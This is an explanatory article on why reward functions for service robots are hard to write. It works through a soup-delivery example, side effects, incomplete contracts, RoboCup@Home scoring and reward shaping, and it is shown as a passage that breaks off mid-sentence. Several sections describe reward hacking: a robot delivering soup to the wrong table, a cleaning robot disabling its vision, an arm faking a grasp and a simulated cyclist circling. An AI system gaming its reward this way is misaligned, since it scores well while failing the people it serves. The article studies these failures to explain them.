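# Why it is hard to write a reward function for a service robot, and what human feedback can add

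## What does a service robot have to get right, and what is a reward function?

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people outside factories, such as serving food, delivering parcels, tidying rooms or assisting patients. The International Organization for Standardization's definition is slightly wider, covering any robot in personal or professional use that performs "useful tasks for humans or equipment", as quoted in *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and nearly half of them move goods, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Hospitality robots are the second-largest group, though most of those guide visitors, show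 information or provide a video link. Lee's *Robots patrol parks, serve meals in Seoul's wealthy Gangnam District* (2026) describes a municipal trial in which robots serve meals, purify indoor air and help sanitation workers.

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a service robot. The designer writes a rule, called the reward function, that gives the robot a number for each step it takes, and the robot learns by trial and error to behave in whatever way produces the highest total. Writing this rule is hard partly because people want many things from one delivered bowl of soup, and the total has to reflect all of them.

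### What "done right" includes

A correctness criterion is a condition that the people affected by a task require before they consider it done right. In a restaurant, these people include the guest who ordered, but also the owner, the cooks and the family at the next table, most of whom never state their requirements.

The clearest criteria concern the end result, such as the right soup at the right table or, at home, the clean mug in the cupboard. Even these leave room for interpretation. Aerovant's *Catering Delivery APP User Manual 1.4* (2026), a guide to delivery robots that run on the Keenon platform, describes an "approximate arrival" option that lets the robot complete its task anywhere within one metre of the destination. If the robot stops a metre from the table, whether it has delivered the soup depends on whether the guest can reach it.

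A robot should also stay out of restricted zones and slow down near people on the way. Nobody can check this from the final scene, because the bowl may be at the correct table even if the robot went through a restricted kitchen to get there.

The steps of some tasks also have to happen in the right order. A restaurant robot should bring the starter before the main course, and a household robot should wipe the table before it lays the plates. Pudu's *BellaBot Pro Operation Guide V1.0-240624* (2024) describes a restaurant delivery robot that can carry food for several tables. Staff can choose whether it takes the shortest route or visits the tables in the order they entered them.

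Side effects are changes to the world that nobody asked for. On 28 September 2026, a patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, failed to recognise the lower part of a folding table as an obstacle and drove into it. About 20 flower pots fell off and broke (김, 2026, *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*). The table was in the square for a campaign promoting the city's flowers and farm produce. A person describing a patrol robot's job is unlikely to mention that it shouldn't break flower pots.

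Finally, a service robot has to suit personal and social preferences. Some diners enjoy a robot that sings when it arrives, while others find it tiresome, and the same person may want different behavior at a birthday than at a business lunch. Pudu's guide describes settings for music, voices and facial expressions, and an angry face that the robot may show to someone who keeps touching its head.

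These kinds of criteria overlap. A spill spoils the end result, because the guest gets half a bowl, and it is also a side effect, because somebody may slip on the floor. Sorting the criteria is still useful, because a designer who has thought hard about one kind may have written nothing down for another.

A recent accident shows how many requirements the list has to include. On 14 November 2026, a serving robot carrying hot galbitang, a short-rib soup, collided with a young child in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), security footage shows the robot moving along the aisle while the child glances back and walks on without looking ahead. The soup spilled onto the child's arm and caused second-degree burns, which doctors want to monitor for a year. In *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상…“형사 고소 진행중”*, reporter 민 (2026) quoted the guardian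 as saying the child was neither running nor playing. The guardian is in talks with the restaurant's insurer and is pursuing a criminal complaint. Online, some people blamed the guardian for poor supervision, while others answered that a family restaurant should expect children in the aisle.

Neither report describes the robot's software or ties the accident to a reward function. But the accident shows that a delivery "done right" involves more than bringing the order to the correct table on time. The guardian proposed covering the food and putting hot dishes on a lower shelf. Both remedies concern how people build and load the robot. A robot that had learned to drive more gently would still have been carrying an open bowl, so a better reward function for driving can meet only part of the requirement.

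### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides an attempt at a task into steps. At each step the robot is in some state, which includes where it stands, what is on its tray and where the people are. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or setting the bowl down. The state then changes, partly by chance, since a guest may push back a chair. The robot also gets a reward, a single number that the reward function computes from the state and the action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy.

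One reward on its own says little about whether an action was wise. Turning away from table 7 may be the right thing to do if the direct way is blocked, even though the benefit comes only twenty steps later. The learning algorithm therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole attempt. For an attempt of n steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

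The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about 35% as much. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A discount factor below 1 encourages the robot to collect its rewards early and keeps the total finite in tasks with no natural end.

During training, the robot typically makes many attempts at the task, often in simulation at first. Some of its actions follow the current policy and others are experiments, because a robot that only repeated its best known behaviour would never find a better one. After each attempt or each step, the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to high returns. It aims for a high expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes, because chance affects every attempt.

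Anything the designer wants but leaves out of the reward function does not affect training. If two behaviours earn the same expected return, training gives the robot no reason to favour one, even if the restaurant owner strongly prefers it. Relying on the reward function also makes the method appealing. The function scores what happens and the robot learns how to achieve it, so the designer doesn't have to work out every movement in advance.

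### Soup for table 7

For example, a robot stands at the serving counter with a bowl of soup for table 7. The short route takes 12 steps, 4 of them through a kitchen that is off limits to the robot. The route around the kitchen takes 30 steps. Table 3 is 6 steps away by a route that avoids the kitchen. The robot can set the soup down at either table, or it can refuse the order at the start.

The designer writes a short reward function. Setting the soup down adds 10 and ends the attempt. Each step, including the last, subtracts 0.1 so that the robot does not dawdle. Refusing the order scores 0. With γ = 1, the return for a delivery is 10 minus a tenth of the number of steps.

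| What the robot does | Steps | Steps in the kitchen | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the soup to table 7 through the kitchen | 12 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Carries the soup to table 7 around the kitchen | 30 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Carries the soup to table 3 | 6 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Refuses the order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner wants the 30-step delivery, which has only the third-highest return of the four. A robot that maximises this return takes the soup to table 3, where nobody ordered it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring high on the reward function while failing at what its designer intended. The route through the kitchen also scores 1.8 points higher than the route around it, because going around takes 18 more steps.

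Discounting makes matters slightly worse for the owner, because the +10 arrives later on the longer route. With γ = 0.99, the trip through the kitchen is worth about 7.8 and the trip around it about 4.9, so the gap grows from 1.8 to nearly 3. The example keeps γ = 1 so that the sums are easy to check.

The designer's reward function has no term for which table gets the soup, and none for the kitchen. The numbers it does include are each reasonable, since the robot should be rewarded for a delivery and penalized for dawdling.

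### How today's serving robots work

Serving robots in restaurants avoid this trap because, as far as their makers' manuals show, people tell them where to go and where not to. According to Bear Robotics' *How to Use*, the manual for its Servi Plus robot, staff first drive the robot around the room while its cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, build a map. They then mark the tables, chairs and restricted spaces. During service, they load a tray, pick a destination on the screen and press GO. The whole installation takes at least 14 minutes for a room with ten tables, according to the company's own tests, cited in Bear Robotics' *Bear Universe*.

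Bear Robotics' *Location* describes the robot's map as an image in which white marks floor that the robot may cross, black marks occupied space and grey marks unmapped areas. The scanner sits low on the robot's base, so a chair appears as four dots, one for each leg, and a table as its central column. A destination such as "table 7" is a stored point on this image, plus the direction the robot should face. The robot delivers to the right table if one person placed that point correctly and another tapped the correct name.

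Staff can also draw rules of conduct on a map. ugo's *Zone settings*, a help page for another make of service robot, describes keep-out zones, which the robot cannot enter, and zones with a speed limit. On the BellaBot Pro, staff can set the delivery speed between 0.2 and 1.2 metres per second. The default is 0.7, and a "Smooth Mode" for dishes with a little soup limits the robot to 0.5. If something blocks the way, the robot waits, for 30 seconds by default, and then plans a new route. If a guest takes a dish meant for another table, the robot can play a voice prompt to point out the mistake. Pudu's smaller machine, the KettyBot, goes to the chosen table "along the predetermined path", according to Pudu's *Mapping Instructions*. That guide also warns staff not to load drinks that spill easily, because they could damage the robot.

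Suppose a restaurant uses one of these machines. The manager has marked the kitchen as restricted, so when the waiter taps 7, the robot takes the soup to table 7 by a longer route that avoids the kitchen. The robot has no score that it could raise by going to table 3 instead. Many of the criteria described earlier appear in the manuals as separate settings that a person fills in.

These robots can also fail because a waiter taps the wrong number or the sensors miss something. Bear Robotics says its robot may miss obstacles such as objects less than 5 centimetres thick, things that hang in the air, mirrors and glass, and tells staff to press the emergency stop if a person suddenly appears in front of it. The broken flower pots in Goyang were also a detection failure, which can be explained without a faulty reward.

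The manuals do not mention rewards. Parts of these robots may still have been trained with reinforcement learning, since a manual for waiters would be unlikely to mention it. But according to the manuals, operators give the robot their requirements through map markings and menu choices. Even with the newest feature in Aerovant's manual, which lets customers make spoken requests through ChatGPT, the robot can lead them only to places that someone has already loaded into it.

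Settings like these are enough for a robot that drives between known points on a flat floor, but they are much less useful for a robot with hands. A floor plan can't show how to pick up a wet bowl or pass a full cup to someone whose hand shakes, so researchers use learning for such tasks. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, distinguished two broad approaches. In imitation learning, the robot learns from an expert's examples, and in reinforcement learning, it gets a reward function. Neither requires the designer to describe the behaviour exactly. Bharadhwaj observed that the rules of a game usually supply the reward, but that it is unclear what the reward should be for a robot that hands a person a cup of water.

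Bharadhwaj's example is similar to the soup example. A robot learns to pick up a cup of water and place it on a table, and it is rewarded when the cup is in the desired spot. Spilling water along the way doesn't reduce the reward, even if there is electronic equipment on the table. A careful person might move the electronics aside before touching the cup, but it is hard to think of a simple reward that would teach a robot to do the same.

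The problem concerns robots whose behaviour comes from a reward, which seems to be true of few of the trolleys in today's restaurants. It matters more for the general-purpose machines that companies hope to put into homes and dining rooms. That market is still young. IFR put full-size humanoid robots at about 7,000 units in 2025, and noted that most current uses are specialised and often need a human operator. A designer can also combine the two methods by restricting a learned policy with keep-out zones, but this helps only with the criteria that somebody has thought to draw. The robot in the soup example has no keep-out zones or drawn path, only a reward of +10 for setting the bowl down and a penalty of 0.1 at every step.

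## Why can the designer not simply list every criterion?

If the designer leaves out a criterion, training will sacrifice it for any gain, however small, in something the reward counts. In the soup example, the designer took "delivered" to mean "on table 7" but wrote a formula that gives 10 points for any table, so table 3 scored higher. The obvious fix is to give the 10 points only for table 7.

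| What the robot does | Return if any table counts | Return if only table 7 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the soup to table 3 | 9.4 | −0.6 |
| Carries the soup to table 7 through the kitchen | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Carries the soup to table 7 around the kitchen | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Refuses the order | 0 | 0 |

Table 3 drops to last place because the robot takes six steps to get there and earns nothing. But the kitchen route still scores higher than the long way. It would do so even if it saved only one step, because the formula has no penalty to offset the 0.1 points gained.

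If the designer adds a large enough term for the kitchen, the long route scores higher. But the reward function still omits every criterion nobody has mentioned. A half-empty bowl delivered to table 7 earns the same 10 points as a full one. If the robot can save one step by taking a corner so fast that soup spills onto the floor, that delivery scores 7.1 and a careful one scores 7.0. The designer could add a term for spills too, but only after thinking of them.

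Some omissions stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the designer left out a rule against entering the kitchen, but the shortest route to table 7 happened to avoid it. The robot would avoid the kitchen too, and the owner would have no sign that the rule was missing until someone moved the furniture and the shortest route went through the kitchen.

### Side effects and loopholes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. Amodei and colleagues argued that the designer should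 have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody can write that directly into a reward function.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this kind of damage a negative side effect and uses the term reward hacking for "easy" solutions that exploit the formula. A cleaning robot that earns its reward when it finds no mess might disable its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. In the soup example, the trip through the kitchen resembles a side effect and the delivery to table 3 resembles a hack, and both come from a gap between the formula and what the owner wants.

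Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019) describes a hack that a researcher named Biyik ran into while programming a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. Biyik listed three conditions: the hand must be closed, the object must be above a certain height, and the hand must be at the same height as the object. The robot rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, hit it upward and made a fist next to it in the air, which briefly met all three conditions. The list did not say that the cylinder must be inside the hand, a condition that a human reader assumes without noticing. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but the list was not careless.

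It is also hard to replace the list with one general penalty for any change to the surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered several versions. If the robot loses points whenever the room differs from its starting state, it has a reason to resist changes that other people make, so a serving robot could gain by keeping guests from pulling out their chairs. A better version compares the room with what it would have looked like had the robot done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying something heavy, because suddenly letting go would not be passive. The result also depends on how the designer measures change, since a spinning fan can count as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time.

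According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning systems, most approaches to side effects compare the result of the robot's actions with what would happen if it did nothing. One of the environments is based on the box-pushing game Sokoban but rewards only reaching the goal, to test whether a learner avoids changes that are hard to undo. A general penalty for side effects could catch some things the designer forgot, but the designer must still decide which changes matter, because putting soup on table 7 also changes the room.

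### What a waiter knows without being told

Restaurant owners don't give their waiters a complete list of criteria either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions with employment and sales contracts, which economists and lawyers have long studied. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, and in practice almost nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out terms the parties intend: the buyer need not pay for rotten peas, and the farmer need not deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

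The reasons contracts have gaps apply fairly well to robot rewards. People who draft contracts can't foresee every circumstance, and at some point further thinking no longer seems worth the effort. They also leave out things that no court could verify, much as a designer leaves out things that no known method can turn into a workable reward. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also observed that designers often mistake several tasks for one. For example, "get coffee" includes not harming the people in the break room.

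Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes, pays by the box, and says nothing about vases because there are none. If a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad name or feeling ashamed. The written agreement does not mention vases, but courts and customs supply the missing terms, and both sides know this when they make the agreement. A robot that maximises a written reward for carrying boxes has only the written terms, so it has no reason to avoid the vase.

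Human workers also exploit gaps in their incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cited the economists' example of a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. One remedy from economics is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure, as when a school pays teachers a fixed salary so that they don't teach only for the test. The soup designer could similarly drop the penalty of 0.1 per step. Both routes to table 7 would then score 10, so training would no longer favour the kitchen route, but it wouldn't favour the long one either. The robot would also have no reason to deliver the soup before it got cold.

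Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that writing a community's norms into a robot was as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so heavily on the situation. If the robot is moving boxes of medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody cares whether it breaks a vase, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed instead that robots should be able to consult a community's norms as people do.

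*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in household robots, tests for something like this. In one scenario, the robot must ask someone about dinner, but the person is in a closed private room, and the rule is to knock and get permission before entering. If the person refuses, the robot should ask its question from the doorway. The order doesn't mention the door, so the robot has to combine it with a rule from elsewhere. The soup robot has no such rule, because it was trained only on the reward.

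### A theorem about incomplete rewards

An incomplete reward can still produce something useful. A robot that carries the soup through the kitchen still brings the guest some soup. But *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete reward eventually leaves people worse off, with no limit on how much worse.

Their model describes the world by L attributes, such as speed of service or care in carrying, each with a floor below which it can't fall. People's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are feasible, and raising one attribute leaves fewer resources for the others. The robot's reward is also continuous, but it depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually,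 always within the feasible combinations, and eventually maximizes its reward.

Their simpler result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose that the reward omits care in carrying, and that care is still above its minimum at the end. The robot could then take slightly less care and use the freed resources to go slightly faster. This would increase its reward, so the state wasn't final.

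Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the model with a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the best outcome for people is 5 of each, a total of 20. A system rewarded for only the first two raises each of those to about 7.1 and lowers the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

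The main theorem also requires that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states at least as good as u form a compact set, which here means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any u, however low, any incomplete reward and any attribute missing from it, the robot will drive utility down to u or below if the floor of that attribute is low enough.

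1. Collect all feasible states that are at least as good as u. Because the collection is compact, one of its states has the highest reward. (If the collection is empty, people are already worse off than u.)
2. Starting from that state, take a little of the missing attribute away and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts. A low floor guarantees that there is something left to take. The reward is now higher than anywhere in the collection.
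3. The robot pushes its reward as high as it can go, so it eventually passes the best reward in the collection. At that point the world has left the collection, and every feasible state outside it is worse than u.

The converse also holds. If the collection isn't compact, some attribute can rise or fall forever while utility stays at u or better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used this to construct an incomplete reward, and a way of pursuing it, that never leaves people permanently below u.

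A restaurant only partly fits these assumptions. Speed and care compete, because gentle driving takes time and avoiding the kitchen adds 18 steps. But choosing the right dish doesn't make it harder to choose the right table. Many criteria are also either met or not, whereas the model's attributes vary by degree. The compactness condition seems plausible, since no gain in speed would make up for ever worse injuries.

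The assumption about floors matters most. A robot that drives through the kitchen can do little worse than annoy the cooks and break a hygiene rule, but one that is careless with hot soup can scald a child. The theorem also describes the result of maximizing the reward for a long time. Utility may rise at first, as in the content example, and a robot whose training stops early may never reach the point where utility falls. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out every short reward function, but it suggests that a designer should worry about leaving out criteria that compete with something in the reward and can go very badly wrong.

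Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied rewards that people revise at regular intervals. Every revision can leave people better off if three conditions hold: the reward always covers the attributes that matter most to them at that moment, relative to the resources each one uses; the robot wastes nothing; and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Because what matters most changes as the robot works, the list of attributes is never finished.

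### How long the list gets when experts write it

Organisers of robot competitions have been revising such lists for years. *Rules & Regulations* (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules of RoboCup@Home, an annual contest for autonomous service robots. In the Restaurant Challenge, the robot enters a real restaurant it has never seen. It has 15 minutes to spot customers who wave or call, take their orders, pass them to a barman and serve two items per order.

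The score sheet for this test grew from 9 lines in RoboCup@Home's *Rulebook* (2022) to 11 in its *Forms & Score Sheets* (2024) and 15 in its *Forms & Score Sheets* (2026), not counting three special lines for matters such as failing to attend. Much of the growth comes from dividing old criteria into smaller ones. In 2022 a single line covered taking and serving an order. The 2026 sheet has separate lines for confirming the order with the customer, telling the barman, picking up the items, returning to the table and serving. It also subtracts points if the robot makes no eye contact, or if guests have to take the items from its tray or hand themselves.

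Even so, no 2026 score sheet has a line for serving the wrong table or entering a forbidden room. The robot loses points for spilling milk in a test where it prepares breakfast, but the restaurant sheet doesn't mention spills. In 2024, the organisers did score similar criteria, giving points in one test for bringing a drink to the right person and in another for avoiding an area closed off with retractable barriers. The 2022 rulebook had a test in which one room was forbidden to party guests, and the robot had to escort them out. The league removed that test in 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of rulebook*, a record of changes to the rules.

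The missing lines probably do little harm, because people run the contest. A referee is unlikely to give points for "Serve the order to the customer" if the soup goes to someone else. The 2026 rules also contain broad clauses that leave a lot to human judgement. Unless a rule states otherwise, the robot should behave as "a polite and friendly human would", and anyone in doubt may ask any non-scientist how they would do the task. In the restaurant, any physical contact with people or furniture leads to an emergency stop, whatever the score. When people interpret the rules differently, the technical committee and the referees decide.

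The section on fair play forbids teams from trying to score without attempting to solve the task. This is in effect a ban on reward hacking, and it can work because the teams are people who understand what the organisers want. A designer could use the same rule in the soup robot's reward function only if somebody could express it as a number.

Some criteria have proved too hard to score even for human judges. The 2024 restaurant score sheet offered 50 points for the robot's social performance, but the 2025 rules dropped the bonus for perceived social intelligence because it was impractical to evaluate at the event, according to ecosyste.ms. The rules can also change after they are declared final. In *RoboCup@Home 2026 Rulebook*, Rügemer (2025) announced the final version for the technical committee but allowed for further clarifications and score updates, and a revision followed in January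 2026.

The contest's score sheet is meant for ranking teams, not training robots, so the rule writers had no reason to close every loophole. They also try to keep the rules short. Still, the contest shows how much specialists leave to referees and common sense, even after years of practice.

### When a short list is enough

A short list of criteria may be enough for a robot that works in one closed, well-mapped place, such as a restaurant's dining room. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact test for a simple case in which a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. A simplified reward can be hacked exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

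Suppose that cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the designer gives one point per room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). If the bedroom were worth 2, the two choices would be equally good and giving one point per room would do no harm.

The same test works for the soup. With 10 points for table 7 only, the kitchen route scores higher than the long way, but the owner prefers the long way. If the owner locks the kitchen door or marks the kitchen as a keep-out zone on the robot's map, the remaining choices score 7.0 for the long way, 0 for refusing and −0.6 for table 3. The owner would presumably rank them in the same order. The reward still omits the kitchen, but this no longer matters because the robot can't go there.

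Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that if the robot can't change any of the attributes missing from its reward, and the reward gives the others the same value people do, every gain in reward is an equal gain for people. They warned that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things alone. In a closed setting, people can do part of this with lids, locked doors and speed limits, much as they already do with today's serving robots.

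This works only while the setting stays as it was when someone checked it. The setting changed in Goyang, where the folding table stood in the square for a campaign, and in Pocheon, where the child walked into the aisle. RoboCup@Home deliberately prevents teams from checking the setting beforehand by keeping the restaurant secret until the test starts and disqualifying teams that map it in advance.

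A list of criteria is also more likely to work if the robot can do very little. Biyik's setting had only an arm, a table and a cylinder, but a list of three conditions still failed because the arm could do things with the cylinder that Biyik hadn't considered. A trolley that only drives between stored points can surprise the designer in fewer ways. If it also has an arm to set the bowl down, it could tip soup into a guest's lap, and a locked kitchen door wouldn't prevent that.

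## How much should each criterion count?

Even with a complete list of criteria, the soup robot's behavior depends on how the designer weights them. The reward function has to combine the criteria into one number, and the weights determine how much of one the robot gives up for another. The function already subtracts 0.1 for each step of delay. Suppose the designer gives the 10 points only at table 7 and now also subtracts a penalty p for each step in the kitchen.

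### The price of a step in the kitchen

The short route has 4 steps in the kitchen, so its return falls from 8.8 to 8.8 − 4p, while the return of the route around stays at 7.0. The robot goes around only if p exceeds 0.45. A designer who tries p = 0.5 sees the right behaviour and may conclude that the penalty needs no further adjustment.

Then the owner puts in a salad bar, which lengthens the route around the kitchen to 60 steps. A delivery by that route now returns 4.0, so the robot takes it only if p exceeds 1.2. With p = 0.5, it goes back to crossing the kitchen. If stacked chairs block that route, the robot can cross the kitchen or refuse the order for a return of 0. It refuses only if p exceeds 2.2.

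To keep the robot out of the kitchen, p has to exceed what the robot loses by staying out, divided by the number of kitchen steps. Both depend on the building, so the p required can change even though the owner's opinion of robots in the kitchen hasn't. In a restaurant where the short route includes only one kitchen step, p must exceed 1.8 to make the robot take a 30-step detour and 8.8 to make it refuse.

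The penalty p can also be too high. Setting it to 1,000 works in the example as it stands. But suppose the way around passes the kitchen door, and on one trip in a hundred the robot swerves a step over the threshold to avoid a guest. The penalty then averages 10 points per trip, which brings the expected return of a careful delivery to −3.0, so the robot refuses every order. The upper limit on p, like the lower one, depends on the room.

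The discount factor acts as another weight, although designers may think of it as a technical setting. Suppose it replaces the step cost, and the kitchen steps are the fifth to the eighth of the short route. The penalty p must then exceed these values:

| How delay counts | Detour of 30 steps | Detour of 60 steps | Detour blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per step, γ = 1 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| No step cost, γ = 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 2.37 |
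| No step cost, γ = 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.72 | 1.88 |

Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.95 nearly triples the penalty needed for the 30-step detour.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used the term misweighting for a reward that has the right criteria but the wrong relative importance. They tried four such rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and an arcade game, and listed one as leading to worse behaviour, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly. They also found that longer training eventually lowered the true score in the arcade game, where the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. Of five rewards that measured the wrong thing or covered too small an area, four led to worse behaviour. Nine cases are not many, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, where a weight can be quite wrong for a given building and still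 fall on the right side of the threshold.

Finding the right weights can take a lot of trial and error. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) described an engineer teaching a simulated four-legged robot to trot without scraping its body or letting its feet slip. The engineer raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the scraping stopped. A weight of 10,000 on slipping also worked, but the robot's speed score fell from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer went back to 1,000. The weight that finally fixed the gait made the feet slip slightly more again. Tuning these three criteria took nine rounds, and Kim and colleagues estimated that tuning a walking robot's reward usually takes several months.

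### Four published numbers

Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, trained a simulated robot arm to sort six objects from a central table onto two side tables. They compared the task to sorting laundry. Their reward function has four numbers:

- 0.4 for each object placed correctly, except the last
- 1 when all the objects are in place
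- −1 for a misplaced object, which also ends the attempt
- −0.01 for each step after the 18th

Each object takes three steps (grab, move, drop), so a perfect attempt takes 18 steps and earns 3 points. An unfinished attempt ends after about 250 steps.

The robot learned with γ = 0.9, which changes how much each reward counts. From the reward values alone, finishing seems to matter most and hurrying a little. Seen from the start, however, the first object's 0.4 is worth 0.32 and the final 1 is worth only 0.17, because it comes 15 steps later. Delaying every placement by one step lowers the discounted return by a tenth, or about 0.11, while the penalty on the 19th step lowers it by 0.0015. The discount factor therefore discourages delay some 70 times as strongly as the penalty that Moreira and colleagues added for that purpose.

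Discounting can even reverse which action is better for the robot. Without discounting, a robot that doesn't know where anything belongs loses about 2.3 points if it does nothing until the attempt ends, so it would do better to misplace an object at once and lose 1. With γ = 0.9, the loss from doing nothing is about 0.015 measured from the start and never more than 0.1 measured from any later step, so the robot does better to stand still.

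It would still guess where the last object goes, because a blind guess between the two tables averages 0 points (half the time +1, half the time −1), while holding on to the object loses up to 0.1 points. Whether a household would want that guess depends on what happens when a dirty shirt ends up on the clean pile.

The reward has no term for knocking things over. Moreira and colleagues reported that the arm sometimes threw other objects off the table, which kept the best scores between 2.5 and 3. When the robot knocks an object off, it misses only the points it could still have earned with that object, whereas when it misplaces one, it loses a full point and the attempt ends. That is fine for simulated blocks in a study comparing ways of learning, but with cups, most people would presumably want a larger penalty for knocking one off the table than for misplacing it.

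### Paying for progress

The 0.4 for each object is partly there to help the robot learn. At first a robot acts mostly at random. If it earned nothing until all six objects were in place, it might try for a very long time without learning that it had done anything right. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping.

Shaping can lead a robot to repeat the same actions for reward. In Moreira and colleagues' simulation, the arm can't pick up an object again once it has placed it. Without that rule, if every correct placement earned the same reward, the arm could lift one cube and put it back over and over, earning 0.4 each time.

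The soup robot has the same problem if the designer adds 0.5 for every step that brings it closer to table 7 and nothing for steps away. Each time the robot steps forward and back, it earns 0.5 and loses 0.2, for a gain of 0.3 points. With no time limit, it can earn more by pacing than by delivering the soup. With a time limit, it paces for as long as it can and delivers at the last moment.

This happened in a 1998 experiment, cited by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider. They rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but did not punish it for moving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

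Klassen's lecture presents the remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state is. When the robot moves from s to the next state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1 this is simply the change in potential. Moving towards the table earns points and moving away loses the same number. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms are

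(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their order stays the same. A loop that returns to its starting point adds nothing when γ = 1. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a general form of this condition is both necessary and sufficient for leaving the best policy unchanged.

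For the soup, the designer could set the potential to −0.5 times the number of steps left on the shortest route to table 7. The potential would start at −6, and the designer would set it to 0 at the end of every attempt, including a refusal. The return would then be 14.8 for the kitchen route, 13.0 for the way around, 6.0 for refusing and 5.4 for table 3. Pacing would lose 0.2 each time.

The gap between the two routes is still 1.8, so p must still exceed 0.45. Potential-based shaping preserves the order in which the original reward ranks the robot's options, including any mistakes in that order. The potential must also be zero at the end, whether the robot delivers or refuses. If the designer forgot this for refusals and left the potential at −6, shaping would add 6 to deliveries and nothing to refusals. With the way around blocked, the robot would then refuse only if p exceeded 3.7 instead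 of 2.2.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, shaping of this kind has the same effect as starting the robot with better estimates of how good each action is. But designers have not widely adopted this kind of shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observed that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler shaping without the guarantee. One reason may be that people find it hard to express what they know as a potential for every state.

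### Setting a limit instead

An owner who says "never through the kitchen" isn't naming a price. A constrained Markov decision process comes closer to what the owner means. It keeps the reward for the task and counts violations separately, as a cost c at each step with a limit d:

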